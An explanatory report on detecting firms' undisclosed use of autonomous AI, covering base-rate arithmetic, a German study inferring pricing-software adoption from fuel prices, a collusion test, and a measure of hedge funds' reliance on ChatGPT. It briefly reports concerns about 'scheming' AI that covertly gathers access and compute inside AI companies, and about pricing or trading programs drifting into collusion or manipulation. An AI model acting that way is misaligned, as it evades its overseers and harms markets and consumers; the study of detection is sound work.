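# Detecting undisclosed use of autonomous AI systems inside private firms

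## What is undisclosed AI use, and how could an outsider detect it?

A firm's AI use is undisclosed when the firm has not told some interested party about it, such as the public, its investors, its trading partners or its regulator. A firm may tell one party and not another. For example, a bank may describe its trading software to its regulator in confidence but tell its shareholders nothing. Much of this is harmless, because firms keep their methods private for ordinary commercial reasons and outsiders don't need to know which program drafts a firm's memos. The concern is with AI systems that take actions, as some now do by placing orders, changing prices, or writing and running code. When one of these systems goes wrong, it may harm people who never knew it existed.

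Trading firms are a useful case because they guard their methods closely but cannot avoid leaving traces in other people's records, since every trade has another party. Companies that develop AI are a harder case because they can run their newest models in-house for months on work that doesn't involve a public market.

### Systems that firms build and systems that they buy

Internal deployment means using an AI system inside a firm without offering it to outside users. Most writing on the subject is about AI developers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization", and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses nearly the same words. A developer may run a model that the public has never seen. Stix and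 colleagues note that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it.

A hedge fund that licenses a language model and connects it to its order system falls outside that definition, because the fund didn't develop the model. For detection, it makes more sense to count the use of both licensed models and models a firm developed itself. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that firms can use off-the-shelf AI internally, but they exclude most of it because they consider small, specialised systems less likely to cause severe harm. That is reasonable for a report about the most advanced AI, but it fits finance badly, because a small program with authority to trade can do a lot of damage.

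Firms also commonly buy AI systems. Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that UK financial firms reported in a survey, and 53% of those the firms rated highly material, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The Bank of England (the UK's central bank) and the Financial Conduct Authority published the survey in October 2026.

When a firm buys access to a model, the supplier knows that the firm is a customer, and a researcher can often buy the same access and study how the model behaves. If the firm builds its own model, outsiders have neither source of information. If it downloads an open model and runs it on its own machines, anyone can study the model, but the supplier may not know who is using it.

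### Degrees of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement. They treat it as a choice that developers make, separate from how capable the system is. A very able system may have to ask before every step, and a crude one may run unattended. Their scale has five levels, which they name after the role left to the user, from operator at the bottom to observer at the top. Four degrees are enough for trading:

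- The system informs a trader. It reads the overnight company announcements and reports that a chipmaker has cut its sales forecast. What to do about it is the trader's problem.
- The system recommends a trade: sell 50,000 of the chipmaker's shares before noon. If the trader agrees, she enters the order herself.
- The system trades after approval. It prepares the order and sends it when she clicks a button.
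- The system trades alone. It sells the shares, and she finds out from her screen or from the end-of-day report.

An autonomous AI system here means one that takes actions with real consequences without a person approving each one, so only the system that trades alone qualifies. A system that sends ten thousand orders in a week is still autonomous if a manager approved its strategy but none of the individual orders. The UK survey uses slightly different categories. As DIGIT describes them, they include agents that execute actions within predefined rules and agents with "conditional autonomy", which need human approval only for certain actions. Either category could include systems that trade alone some of the time.

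Approval can also involve very little judgment. A trader who clicks through three hundred prepared orders an hour formally approves each one but is probably not judging any of them. FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, said relying on a human in the loop for every agent action is "unlikely to be realistic". So the distinction between trading after approval and trading alone may be unclear inside firms as well as in the definitions.

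An exchange receives the same sell order whether the trader typed it, approved it with a click, or had no part in it. An order that follows a news item within milliseconds is good evidence of automation, because a person would not have had time to click. But conventional trading programs without AI have sent orders at that speed for years, so a fast order is poor evidence of AI.

### Use, autonomy and danger

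An outsider may want to know whether a firm uses AI, whether the AI acts without approval, or whether that use is dangerous. Evidence about one of these questions is easily mistaken for evidence about another. For example, a trading firm's advertisement for machine-learning engineers is some evidence that the firm uses AI, but it shows almost nothing about who approves the firm's trades.

How autonomous an AI system is also doesn't determine how dangerous it is. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs all day in the background without supervision, but whose only tool is a calculator. It is highly autonomous but can do hardly any harm. Conversely, an AI system that never sends an order can still contribute to a market crash if traders at forty funds all follow its recommendation on the same morning.

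"Dangerous" covers several different harms. The simplest is runaway orders, where a system sends orders it should not, faster than staff can stop it, and loses the firm's money while moving prices for everyone else.

AI trading programs may manipulate prices, meaning move them by deception or collusion, without anyone asking them to. Wharton School researchers simulated AI programs trading with one another and found that they could drift into manipulation by responding to each other's moves, without communicating (summarised by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, 2026, in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权*), so a regulator who searched firms using such programs for incriminating messages would find none.

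The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors threats to the financial system, warned in November 2026 that AI agents reacting to similar information could speed up withdrawals and sales. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) adds that this could happen even if every system works as intended, so inspecting one firm at a time would miss the danger to the whole market from many firms selling together. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the committee, has also warned that trading agents could threaten the supply of liquidity, meaning the ease with which others can buy and sell.

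Harm to third parties includes cases with no market effect, such as a payment agent that sends a client's money to the wrong account or a coding agent that breaks software that other companies rely on. The committee considers it still unresolved who should compensate the victims of an automated transaction.

Loss of control means that a system pursues goals its operators did not choose and that they cannot readily stop it. Stix and colleagues worry most about "scheming" systems, which covertly pursue their own goals, gaining access and computing power inside AI companies while helping to build their successors. How likely this is remains disputed. It complicates detection because the firm itself may not know it is happening, and even an honest disclosure would then omit it.

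### Who is looking

A public researcher works with prices, job advertisements, news of accidents, and filings, all of which anyone can download or buy. Two US filings are especially useful. Form 13F is a quarterly list of the US-listed shares that large investment managers hold, and investment advisers describe their business and methods in Form ADV. Public market data usually show a trade and its price, but not who made it.

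An auditor hired by the firm gets access through a contract. If that access is broad enough, the auditor can read the code and the system's logs, interview staff, and check whether a trader clicked before each order. An auditor is therefore the observer best placed to determine whether the system acts autonomously. But the client usually sets the scope, so an auditor given a list of six systems to examine may never hear about a seventh. A duty of confidentiality may also keep the findings from everyone else.

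A regulator with legal powers can demand records from many firms and compare them. Some market regulators can also read algorithm identifiers, which are codes in a trade or order record that identify the algorithm responsible for a decision. But Kwon and Casper, who write about gaps in the laws on AI developers, point out that a power to request documents is of little use to an authority that does not know which firm to ask or what to ask for.

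### The arithmetic of detection

Suppose there are 1,000 trading firms and 20 of them run a hidden autonomous system. The base rate, the share of all firms that have such a system, is then 2%. (In the UK survey, 2% of the firms that answered in full reported broadly autonomous agents, but those firms had told somebody. Nobody knows the figure for firms that have not.) Suppose also that a test based on trading patterns flags 80% of the firms that have a hidden system and wrongly flags 3% of the firms that do not.

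The test catches 16 of the 20 firms that have such a system. It also flags 3% of the other 980, or about 29 firms. These are false positives, firms that are flagged but have no such system. The researcher gets a list of about 45 firms, of which 16 are real cases, so any given firm on the list is more likely to be a false positive than a real case.

The same test does much better or much worse as the base rate changes:

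| Firms with a hidden system, of 1,000 | Real cases flagged | False positives | Share of flagged firms that are real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 29.9 | 5% |
| 20 | 16 | 29.4 | 35% |
| 200 | 160 | 24 | 87% |

Detectors of AI-written text have the same problem. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) works through a case in which 1% of essays are AI-written and the detector catches 95% of them, yet only about 16% of the essays it flags are AI-written. A reader who sees a score of "98% AI-generated" will probably take it as the chance that the essay is AI-written, but the score need not mean that.

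Whether 16 out of 45 is good enough depends on who is using the list. A regulator can write to all 45 firms, ask for their logs, and find 16 hidden systems, which easily justifies the 29 unnecessary letters. A newspaper that printed the list would wrongly accuse 29 firms. About 4 of the 955 firms that the test clears also have a hidden system, but that rate is low partly because only 20 of the original 1,000 firms had one.

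One way to improve the list is to add a second test and keep only the firms that both tests flag. If the second test has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent of the first test's, it flags 80% of the 16 real cases, or 12.8 on average, and 3% of the 29 false positives, or about 0.9. Roughly 94% of the firms on the list are then real cases. But the two tests together miss about 7 of the 20 hidden systems, while one test alone missed 4.

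The calculation is shorter in odds. Before any test, the odds that a firm has a hidden system are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. The test is about 27 times as likely to flag a firm with such a system as a firm without one (80% divided by 3%), a number called the likelihood ratio. A flag multiplies the odds by this ratio, to about 27 to 49, which is the 35% in the table. A flag from a second, independent test of equal accuracy multiplies them by 27 again, to roughly 710 to 49, or 94%.

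The multiplication is valid only if the observations are independent of each other both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false, as *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on false positives in science, explains. Here, they must be independent among firms with a hidden system and also among firms without one. Real evidence about firms will rarely meet this condition. A fund that trades by conventional mathematical models may trade in machine-like patterns and also advertise for machine-learning staff, so a test of trades and a test of job advertisements will tend to flag the same innocent fund. A firm careful enough to disguise its orders will probably also watch the wording of its advertisements, so the two tests will tend to miss the same hidden systems. Tests that both start from Form 13F also share every quirk of that form.

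If the second test wrongly flags half of the 29 false positives instead of 3% of them, the final list contains about 13 real cases and 15 false ones, so 47% are real. If it flags all 29, the share of real cases falls to 30%, which is worse than using one test alone.

A more basic difficulty is that measuring the 80% and the 3% requires a set of firms whose true practice is known. Firms that admit to using autonomous systems could serve as the known users, though they may well trade differently from firms that hide their use. Firms that have disclosed nothing can't be assumed to be non-users.

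### The claim that internal deployment leaves no signals

Kwon and Casper argue that when a company releases an AI system, information reaches regulators from users, researchers, journalists and competitors, even if the company doesn't want it to. Internal deployment, they write, "generates no such signals", and information gets out only through whistleblowers, mandatory accident reports, or the company's own choice to disclose it. If they are right, statistical detection is close to hopeless, and outsiders must rely on disclosure rules and insiders.

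The claim is a premise in a legal argument and concerns companies that build advanced AI, so it needs testing before anyone extends it to a fund or a shop. There is some reason to doubt it even for those companies. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 candidate ways to check whether AI developers are keeping to an international agreement, including a group for finding covert projects. The paper ranks them by an informal judgement of costs and benefits, so the list is a reason to look for signals but doesn't prove that they exist.

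The claim that hidden AI use leaves no trace outside the firm could be challenged by finding a footprint, a trace of the firm's behaviour in data that outsiders hold, that appears much more often when a firm has a hidden system than when it does not. How much more often it must appear depends on the base rate. If 1 firm in 50 has a hidden system, a footprint 27 times as common among those firms would still leave the researcher wrong about most of the firms it flags. For trading firms, the claim is already false if taken literally, because their orders reach an exchange. The version worth testing is that nothing in those orders, or in filings, advertisements and accidents, distinguishes a firm with an autonomous AI system from one with fast conventional software and a busy trader.

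## Can prices show that a firm has handed its pricing to software?

Petrol stations are easier to test than trading firms because their prices are public. By the early 2010s, European fuel retailers could buy software that set pump prices, but they rarely disclosed whether they had, and the suppliers kept their client lists private. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied whether such software raised prices in Germany. They first had to work out which stations used it, so they looked for stations whose pricing patterns changed abruptly.

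### A price record that exists because of a law

Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change "in real time", which in practice means within a minute, to the Market Transparency Unit for Fuels at the Federal Cartel Office. The authorities suspected tacit collusion, in which rivals keep prices high without an explicit agreement, and hoped that better-informed drivers would force prices down. The unit passes the prices on to websites, phone apps and car navigation systems. The economists obtained minute-by-minute prices for 16,027 stations from one of these services, covering January 2016 to December 2018.

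Kwon and Casper's claim that internal deployment generates no outside signals fails here, largely because a law written for other purposes created a record of station prices. A furniture shop could use similar software, but outsiders would usually have no comparable history of its prices to study. The law also makes pricing software more useful to stations, since a program that reads the public feed can respond to a rival's price cut almost at once.

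### Searching for a break

In a December 2020 draft of the article, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) measured three markers of pricing behaviour weekly at every station. They expected software to increase the number of price changes a day and shorten the time a station takes to respond to a rival's change. They thought the third marker, the average size of a price change, could rise or fall.

They then looked for a structural break in each marker, a date at which its pattern changes lastingly. Suppose a station changes its price six times a day until June 2017 and nine times a day afterwards. One average for the whole period fits neither part well, while separate averages before and after June 2017 fit both. The Quandt likelihood-ratio test tries each week in turn as the dividing line and calculates how much the split improves the fit. In its simplest form the calculation is:

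F = ((S₀ − S₁) / k) / (S₁ / (n − 2k))

Here S₀ is the sum of squared errors with one pattern for the whole period, and S₁ is the sum with separate patterns before and after the chosen week. The number of weeks is n, and k is the number of quantities estimated for each pattern, which is one if the pattern is just an average. The week with the highest F is the most likely break date. Because the test tries many weeks, one may have a high F by chance, so the highest F must exceed a higher threshold than if the researcher had chosen the week in advance.

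A statistically significant break appeared in at least one of the three markers at 13,133 stations, or 82%. The economists therefore counted a station as an adopter only if at least two markers had their most likely break within four weeks of each other. The draft's introduction gives the share of stations meeting this rule as about 30%, but its detailed results show 3,323 stations, or 21% of the total.

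The method changed before publication. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary of the version the journal accepted, lists four markers. It keeps the number of price changes and the speed of response, drops their average size, and adds the station's reactions to crude oil prices and local weather. To qualify, a station must show breaks in two of the four markers within four weeks, and about 20% of stations do.

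### How many flagged stations really adopted?

The changes at the breaks were modest. In the draft, stations with a break in the number of price changes went from six a day to nine on average, and those with a break in response time went from 64 minutes to 54. A person could easily manage either. A station that changes its price nine times a day may have done so for years, so the evidence for software comes from the change in activity rather than its level.

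The method therefore needs prices from both before and after a station adopts the software. A station that adopted before January 2016 shows no break in these data, and the economists acknowledge that they would count it as a non-adopter. The same would happen to a station that used the software from the day it opened. A station that phased the software in over a year might not show a sharp enough break either.

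Some stations will also meet the two-marker rule by chance. If a station's three markers broke at independent random dates over three years, two of them would fall within four weeks of each other about 15% of the time. At most 82% of stations had breaks in all three markers, so such coincidences could flag up to about 12% of stations, compared with the 21% actually flagged. Coincidence is more likely with the accepted version's four markers, because they form six possible pairs instead of three.

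The dates of the breaks are better evidence. Over half of the flagged stations had their breaks in the spring or summer of 2017, when the software reportedly became widely available in Germany. The rest, about 1,660 stations, are spread over the other thirty months at roughly 55 a month. If unrelated breaks coincide by chance at that rate, about 1,300 more stations were flagged in those six months than chance would explain, or 8% of all stations. This rough estimate is probably too low, since some stations must have adopted the software at other times. But it suggests that something happened to a large group of stations in mid-2017, and that many individual flags may be false positives.

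Something other than AI could have caused the surge. A brand's headquarters could have changed its pricing policy, a chain could have installed conventional software that follows fixed rules, or new regulation could have taken effect. *The Optimal Reset-Hour of a Once-Daily Petrol Price Increase Limit* (2026) concerns a rule that lets stations raise prices only once a day. Such a rule would probably cause a break in several markers at most stations at once, even if no station installed new software.

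A station's pricing might also show a break because the station is reacting to a rival that has adopted the software. The economists checked this in the nearly 1,300 postcodes with exactly two stations. In 390 of them, only one station was ever flagged as an adopter, and in about 100 both were. If a station's chance of being flagged did not depend on its neighbour, both stations would be flagged in about 70 postcodes, so reactions to rivals could explain some of the flags but probably not many.

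There is little independent confirmation. The December 2017 issue of the German trade magazine *Tankstop* reported that software from the Danish company a2i Systems had been available to German stations since that summer, but a2i told the economists that it had never been active in Germany. Another supplier, Kalibrate, had German brands as clients and in mid-2017 began distinguishing algorithmic from rule-based pricing on its website. That fits the timing but doesn't show that any particular station switched.

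There is also no list of known German adopters for measuring the test's error rates. A Danish fuel company, OK Benzin, bought a2i's software in 2011, and some Dutch Shell stations were using it by 2017. If detailed prices from before and after adoption were available for stations like these, running the same test on them would at least show how often it finds a real adopter.

*Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) infers which online sellers use algorithms without comparing prices before and after adoption. It uses how closely each seller's prices follow the market average, on the reasoning that software sets prices partly in response to competitors' prices. But sellers who buy from the same wholesaler may raise their prices in the same week even without software. This would be a serious problem for petrol, because every station's costs follow the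 price of crude oil.

### What happened to margins

The economists also measured each station's margin, the pump price minus tax and the wholesale price, which averaged 8.3 cents a litre. Simply comparing flagged stations with the others could mislead, because a well-run station might be both more likely to buy software and better at making money. They therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted, on the theory that headquarters helps its stations to install new technology but doesn't respond to conditions at any one of them. The draft gives these estimates:

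| Situation | Change in average margin (cents per litre) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Only station in its postcode, adopts | +0.3 | −0.7 to 1.3 |
| Station with competitors in its postcode, adopts | +0.9 | 0.5 to 1.3 |
| Two stations, one adopts | −0.8 | −2.4 to 0.8 |
| Two stations, both adopt | +3.2 | 0.8 to 5.6 |

An increase of 3.2 cents is about 38%. That estimate has a wide range because it depends on the roughly 100 postcodes where both stations qualified as adopters. The draft also doesn't establish that lone stations gained less than stations with competitors. The estimate for lone stations is close to zero, but its range includes the 0.9 cents found at stations with competitors.

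The estimated size of the effect varies between versions, but the pattern is the same. The average effect of adoption is 9% in the draft and roughly 15% in Clark and Ershov's summary. In markets of two or three stations that all adopt, the effect is almost 40% in the summary and 30% in the description of Ershov's talk at the marketing research institute MSI (2024). The published abstract reports that margins rose only at stations with competitors, and in two- and three-station markets only if every station adopted.

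These results give the flags some support, because flagged stations should not have become more profitable than the others if the flags were pure noise. Mislabelled stations would tend to pull the estimate towards zero, so the true effect of adoption may be larger. But a brand that introduced a new pricing policy without AI could produce the same result. Many of its stations would show breaks, their margins might rise, and the brand-level prediction would misclassify the policy as software.

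The economists tried to reduce this doubt by predicting adoption from local broadband instead of the brand, since most of the software runs online, and got similar results. But conventional pricing software may also need a good connection.

Finer pricing patterns in the two-station markets are harder to attribute to a person at a till. After both stations adopted the software, each became 18 percentage points more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with its own within five minutes, but no more likely to follow a price rise. In markets without adopters, the usually more expensive station undercut the cheaper one on about 10% of days. This almost stopped when both stations adopted. Margins took about a year to rise clearly, which the economists interpret as the programs slowly learning that undercutting is unprofitable.

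Matching a price cut within five minutes is good evidence of automation, though a single fixed rule could do it. The year's delay is more suggestive of software that learns, but it could also reflect managers getting used to a new tool. The delay also describes a group of markets, so it can't identify which stations had learning software.

### Adopting software and handing over control

Even at a correctly flagged station, a person may be setting the prices. Assad and colleagues say they cannot be sure that owners fully handed their pricing over to algorithms. They cite one supplier's statement that 80–90% of station owners do not change the software's default operation, but the supplier has an interest in saying so.

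In a laboratory experiment, *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants chose whether to adopt a pricing algorithm. Many did, but they repeatedly overrode its decisions and undercut algorithmic prices, and there was only limited evidence that the algorithm raised prices. So prices can show that a station's behavior has changed, and sometimes that the change was probably automated. Like the orders that reach an exchange, they don't show whether a person approved them.

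### Testing whether firms adopted together

Competition authorities also want to know whether competing firms that use the same supplier's software agreed to do so. Harrington (2025), in *An economic test for an unlawful agreement*, proposes checking whether the prices of firms using the software rise as more of their competitors adopt it. Such a rise is evidence of an agreement, because if firms decided independently, their average price should not depend on how many others adopted the software.

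A firm deciding alone will pay the supplier at most the extra profit it would make by using the software. If the software sets inflated prices, firms that buy it gain because their rivals charge more, but a firm that declines gains even more because it can undercut all of them. Inflated prices therefore reduce what each firm will pay for the software. The supplier does better by keeping the average price at the competitive level and improving how prices respond to changes in demand.

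If the firms have agreed to adopt together, the supplier can instead maximise their joint profit, as a cartel manager would. As more firms join, fewer outsiders can undercut them, and the group's most profitable price rises. Harrington's *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement*, the 2024 working version, gives formulas for both cases. With the values in his charts, the formulas give an average price of 88 at every adoption rate if there is no agreement. With an agreement, the average is about 97 when a quarter of firms adopt, 113 when half do, and 142 when three quarters do.

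To run the test, an authority needs to know which firms adopted the software, what they charged, and what else affected their prices. The adoption rate must also vary between places or over time. If the authority misses some adopters, it gets the adoption rate wrong, and if it includes firms that never adopted, it averages the wrong prices. Harrington points out that an authority can get a list of adopters from the supplier and the firms through legal discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence in a lawsuit. An outside researcher has to infer adoption first, so all the uncertainty about the petrol-station flags carries over into the test.

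Harrington calls the German study a proof of concept. He also writes that a2i's software was widely adopted in Germany, which a2i denies. His test does not cover the study's most striking comparison, between two-station markets with one adopter and those with two. An agreement between two firms requires both to adopt the software, so the adoption rate cannot vary. With three firms, the rate can rise from two thirds to one, so three-station markets are the smallest that could provide evidence under his test.

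A positive result could have other explanations. Assad and colleagues think that the German programs may have learned not to undercut each other, which would make prices rise with adoption even without any agreement between station owners. Harrington argues in *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law* that a supplier may have an incentive to recommend inflated prices without its clients' knowledge. The test therefore seems most useful for choosing which markets to investigate. Harrington notes in *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel* (2026) that authorities in Brazil and Canada are already investigating petrol markets.

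An investigator who obtains the software can test it directly. Harrington suggests running it under many demand conditions at different adoption rates. Without an agreement, higher adoption should raise prices when demand is stronger than average and lower them when it is weaker, so prices would rise in roughly half of the conditions. With an agreement, higher adoption should raise prices in nearly all conditions.

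*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) explores what an authority could learn without demand data. Its method is to stop the pricing programs from learning, then map how they respond to one another's prices. The hypothesis is that colluding programs leave a recognisable pattern in the map, because a price cut may set off a period of punishment before prices return to their old level.

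## Can a hedge fund's holdings show that it relies on a language model?

Hedge funds, which invest for institutions and wealthy people, keep their orders private, but anyone can compare two of a manager's quarterly Form 13F lists of holdings to see which positions grew and which shrank. In *Generative AI and Asset Management*, Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) used these changes to estimate how many hedge funds rely on ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. They had ChatGPT assess the prospects of listed companies, then checked whether each fund's trades followed the assessments more closely than ordinary financial data could explain.

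The method needs no cooperation from the funds. By contrast, counts such as the one in NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* depend on how funds describe their own strategies.

### From an earnings call to a score

Most large listed companies hold a conference call with investors after publishing their quarterly results. Sheng and colleagues gave ChatGPT the transcripts and asked how each company expected 14 things to change over the next quarter. These included its earnings, revenue, wages, capital spending and employment, as well as its optimism about its industry and the economy. Each answer became a number between −1 (an expected fall) and 1 (an expected rise).

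They then ran two regressions for each hedge fund company in each quarter. A regression finds the weighted combination of variables that best predicts an outcome, which here is the percentage change in the number of shares the company holds in each stock. A newly bought stock counts as a 100% increase, because a percentage change from zero would be infinite. In simplified notation, the regressions are:

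Holding change = a + c·X + error

Holding change = a + b₁·Score₁ + … + b₁₄·Score₁₄ + c·X + error

X stands for five variables: the company's market value, its accounting value relative to its market value, its return on assets, the stock's recent return, and the latest change in analysts' average recommendation. Analysts listen to the same calls, so including their recommendations helps to separate ChatGPT's interpretation from what investors already knew.

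The R² of a regression is the share of the variation in the fund's trades that it explains, from 0 to 1. GenAI Reliance is the difference between the two:

GenAI Reliance = R²(with scores) − R²(without scores)

If the five ordinary variables explain 10% of the variation and adding the scores raises this to 36%, GenAI Reliance is the difference, 0.26. The sample average is also 0.26. The sample covers 644 hedge fund companies and 11,921 company-quarters between 2016 and the third quarter of 2024.

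### Why the raw score proves little

An average of 0.26 looks like heavy reliance on ChatGPT, but adding variables to a regression almost always raises its R², even if the variables are random numbers. Under standard assumptions, 14 useless scores would raise it on average by:

(1 − R²(without scores)) × 14 / (n − 6)

Here n is the number of stocks, and 6 is the number of coefficients in the smaller regression (five variables and a constant). For a fund with 55 stocks and a starting R² of 0.10, the expected rise is 0.9 × 14 / 49, or about 0.26. A fund that has never used ChatGPT could easily get the sample's average score.

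Most of the sample must be like this, because more than four fifths of the company-quarters come from before July 2022, when hardly any fund could have been using ChatGPT or the model behind it. At the median, adding the 14 scores increases R² by 2.2 times the amount the five ordinary variables explain. If all 19 variables were useless, the 14 scores would on average explain 2.8 times as much as the other five variables, so chance could account for most of the typical score.

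Sheng and colleagues deal with this by using a partial F-test to decide which funds are adopters. Written in terms of R², the test is:

F = ((R²(with scores) − R²(without scores)) / 14) / ((1 − R²(with scores)) / (n − 20))

The 20 is the number of coefficients in the larger regression. If the scores are useless, F will usually be close to 1. A company counts as an adopter for the quarter if useless scores would produce an F at least as high as its own at most 1% of the time.

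If ChatGPT's scores raise R² from 0.10 to 0.36 for two funds, the test can still flag one and not the other. The first fund has 120 stocks, so F is (0.26 / 14) / (0.64 / 100), or about 2.9. The test flags this fund because F is above the threshold for its size, about 2.3. The second has 50 stocks, so F is (0.26 / 14) / (0.64 / 30), or about 0.9, far below its threshold of about 2.7. Useless scores would have raised the second fund's R² by 0.29 on average, more than the 0.26 from ChatGPT's scores.

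The same formulas show how much harder it is to flag a fund with few stocks, again starting from an R² of 0.10:

| Stocks | Average rise in R² from useless scores | Rise needed for a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| 120 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 220 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 420 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

The test would detect a fund with 50 stocks only if the fund followed the scores very closely. It can't be run on a fund with 20 stocks or fewer, because the regression has at least as many coefficients as stocks. Many hedge funds deliberately hold few stocks, and one of these could consult ChatGPT before every trade without the test flagging it.

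This also complicates comparisons between funds. In conference slides from May 2025, Sheng and colleagues report that larger companies were more likely to be early adopters. These companies may well have had the staff and money to move first, but they probably also hold more stocks, which would make the same use of ChatGPT easier to detect.

### The jump in 2022

Before 2021, the test flagged about 3% of companies. Sheng and colleagues treat these as false positives because generative AI was not widely available then. They expect 1% from the test itself and attribute the other 2% to funds whose strategies happened to resemble ChatGPT's answers. The flagged share rose to 23% by the end of 2022. After subtracting the 2%, they estimate that 21% of hedge fund companies had adopted generative AI in 2022, over 40% in 2023, and close to 60% in 2024.

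The subtraction is only a rough correction. It assumes that the test catches nearly every user, so the estimates could be much too low if the test misses many of them. For example, if the test flagged 3% of non-users but only half of users, a flagged share of 23% would mean that about 43% of companies were users.

The estimates could also be too high if false positives became more common after 2021. One possible reason is inflation, which surged in 2022. Several of the 14 questions are about wages, input prices and the cost of capital, so a manager who rearranged a portfolio because of inflation might have started to look like a ChatGPT user. Inflation would not easily explain why the share kept rising in 2024, when it was much lower.

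The training cutoff of GPT-3.5, which produced the scores, may also have contributed to the apparent surge in adoption. OpenAI trained the model on text up to September 2021, so when it scored a call from 2018, it may have drawn on what later happened to the company as well as on the transcript. For calls after the cutoff it had only the transcript, as fund managers did at the time. The scores may therefore have begun to match ordinary trading better shortly before the apparent surge. Sheng and colleagues repeated their tests of fund returns using only data from after the cutoff, but that doesn't settle whether the jump in flags is real. Rescoring every call with a newer model whose training covers the whole period would make the scores comparable across years.

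The jump also came rather early. The 23% is a four-quarter average, so if it covers 2022 and the first quarter was still at 3%, the other three must have averaged about 30%. ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that year. Programmers could use an earlier GPT-3.5 model through OpenAI's programming interface from March, so funds could have adopted it before the chatbot was released. But it seems surprising that nearly a third of hedge fund companies would have been trading on the model's output by then.

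In a January 2025 draft, Sheng and colleagues estimated adoption at 19% for 2022 and about 18% for 2023, but by August they had raised the 2023 figure to over 40%. The main performance tests in the January draft ended in mid-2023, so the lower figure may reflect only part of the year. Other researchers supplied the scores from before the second quarter of 2023, and the team extended the series using the same method. If the two groups applied it differently, that could have affected the 2023 estimate, though not the jump in 2022. The estimate for 2024 has been more stable, and ESSEC-Amundi Chair's *AI in Asset Management* (2026), a seminar programme, still gives it as up to 60%.

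### Asking the funds

The petrol study had no list of known adopters. Sheng and colleagues tried to get one by hiring a market research firm, CoreData Research, to survey hedge fund managers in 2025. Of the 644 companies in the sample, 33 took part, or about 5%, and 12 funds from outside the sample also answered. Among the 33, 70% said they used generative AI for investment purposes. They also gave the year they started, which allows a comparison with the estimates from holdings:

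| | Before 2022 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funds reporting use, cumulative | 6% | 21% | 33% | 63% |
| Adoption estimated from holdings | 2% | 21% | 40% | 60% |

The consistency that Sheng and colleagues call "striking" is encouraging, but the 21% figure represents only seven of 33 funds. Even if the 33 were a random sample, the true share in 2022 could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 38%. The funds may also not be typical, since about half manage more than $10 billion and managers interested in AI may be more willing to answer questions about it.

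The survey also counts uses that the test cannot detect. A fund that uses a language model only to write code would answer yes, even though its trades need not follow the scores. However, 91% of users say they use the tools to process data or text such as news and earnings calls, which is closer to the use the test is meant to detect.

A test that flagged 21% of companies at random in 2022 would have matched the survey equally well, so matching totals don't show that the test flags the right funds. Sheng and colleagues also compare individual funds' survey answers with their GenAI Reliance scores. After adjusting for size and other characteristics, they find that funds score 0.034 to 0.045 higher once they report using generative AI. The difference is statistically significant but small, because scores in the full sample have a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they vary) of 0.218.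 If users' and non-users' scores both followed a bell curve with that spread, even the larger difference would mean that a random user outscored a random non-user only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

A more informative check would count how many of the 23 self-declared users and how many of the 10 non-users the F-test flagged. Such small groups would give only rough error rates, but outsiders could begin to judge how reliable a flag on a particular fund is.

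### Objections from a discussant

Goyal (2025) reviewed a version of the study in May 2025, in conference slides also titled *Generative AI and Asset Management*. Because the raw score is never zero, he suggested replacing it with a yes-or-no variable based on the F-test. The average score in the paper's table is 0.260 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 26 percentage points. This is large, and chance is a likely reason. Goyal took the average to be 0.26%, which he thought sounded small.

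The August draft includes a test along the lines he proposed. It defines early adopters as companies that the F-test flagged in either of the first two quarters of 2022 and whose GenAI Reliance was in the top fifth. After mid-2022, these companies' returns improved relative to others', as did those of companies with high raw scores. In the main results, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of GenAI Reliance is associated with an extra 2–4% a year in risk-adjusted return.

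Higher returns would be indirect evidence that the measure picks up something real, as higher margins were for the petrol stations. But funds with fewer stocks tend to get higher raw scores by chance, and the study does not control for the number of stocks. A few large technology companies drove much of the US market's rise in 2023 and 2024. If funds with fewer stocks happened to own more of these companies, those funds would have high scores and high returns without using ChatGPT. The early-adopter test is less vulnerable to this problem because it also requires a significant F-statistic.

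Goyal's most serious objection may be that the method ignores the direction of trades. If a fund always sold companies that ChatGPT rated highly, the scores would predict its trades well and the fund would seem to rely on ChatGPT. He proposed counting only funds that trade in the direction the scores suggest. That would work for questions about revenue or earnings, but it is less clear whether an expected rise in wages or capital spending should lead a fund to buy or sell.

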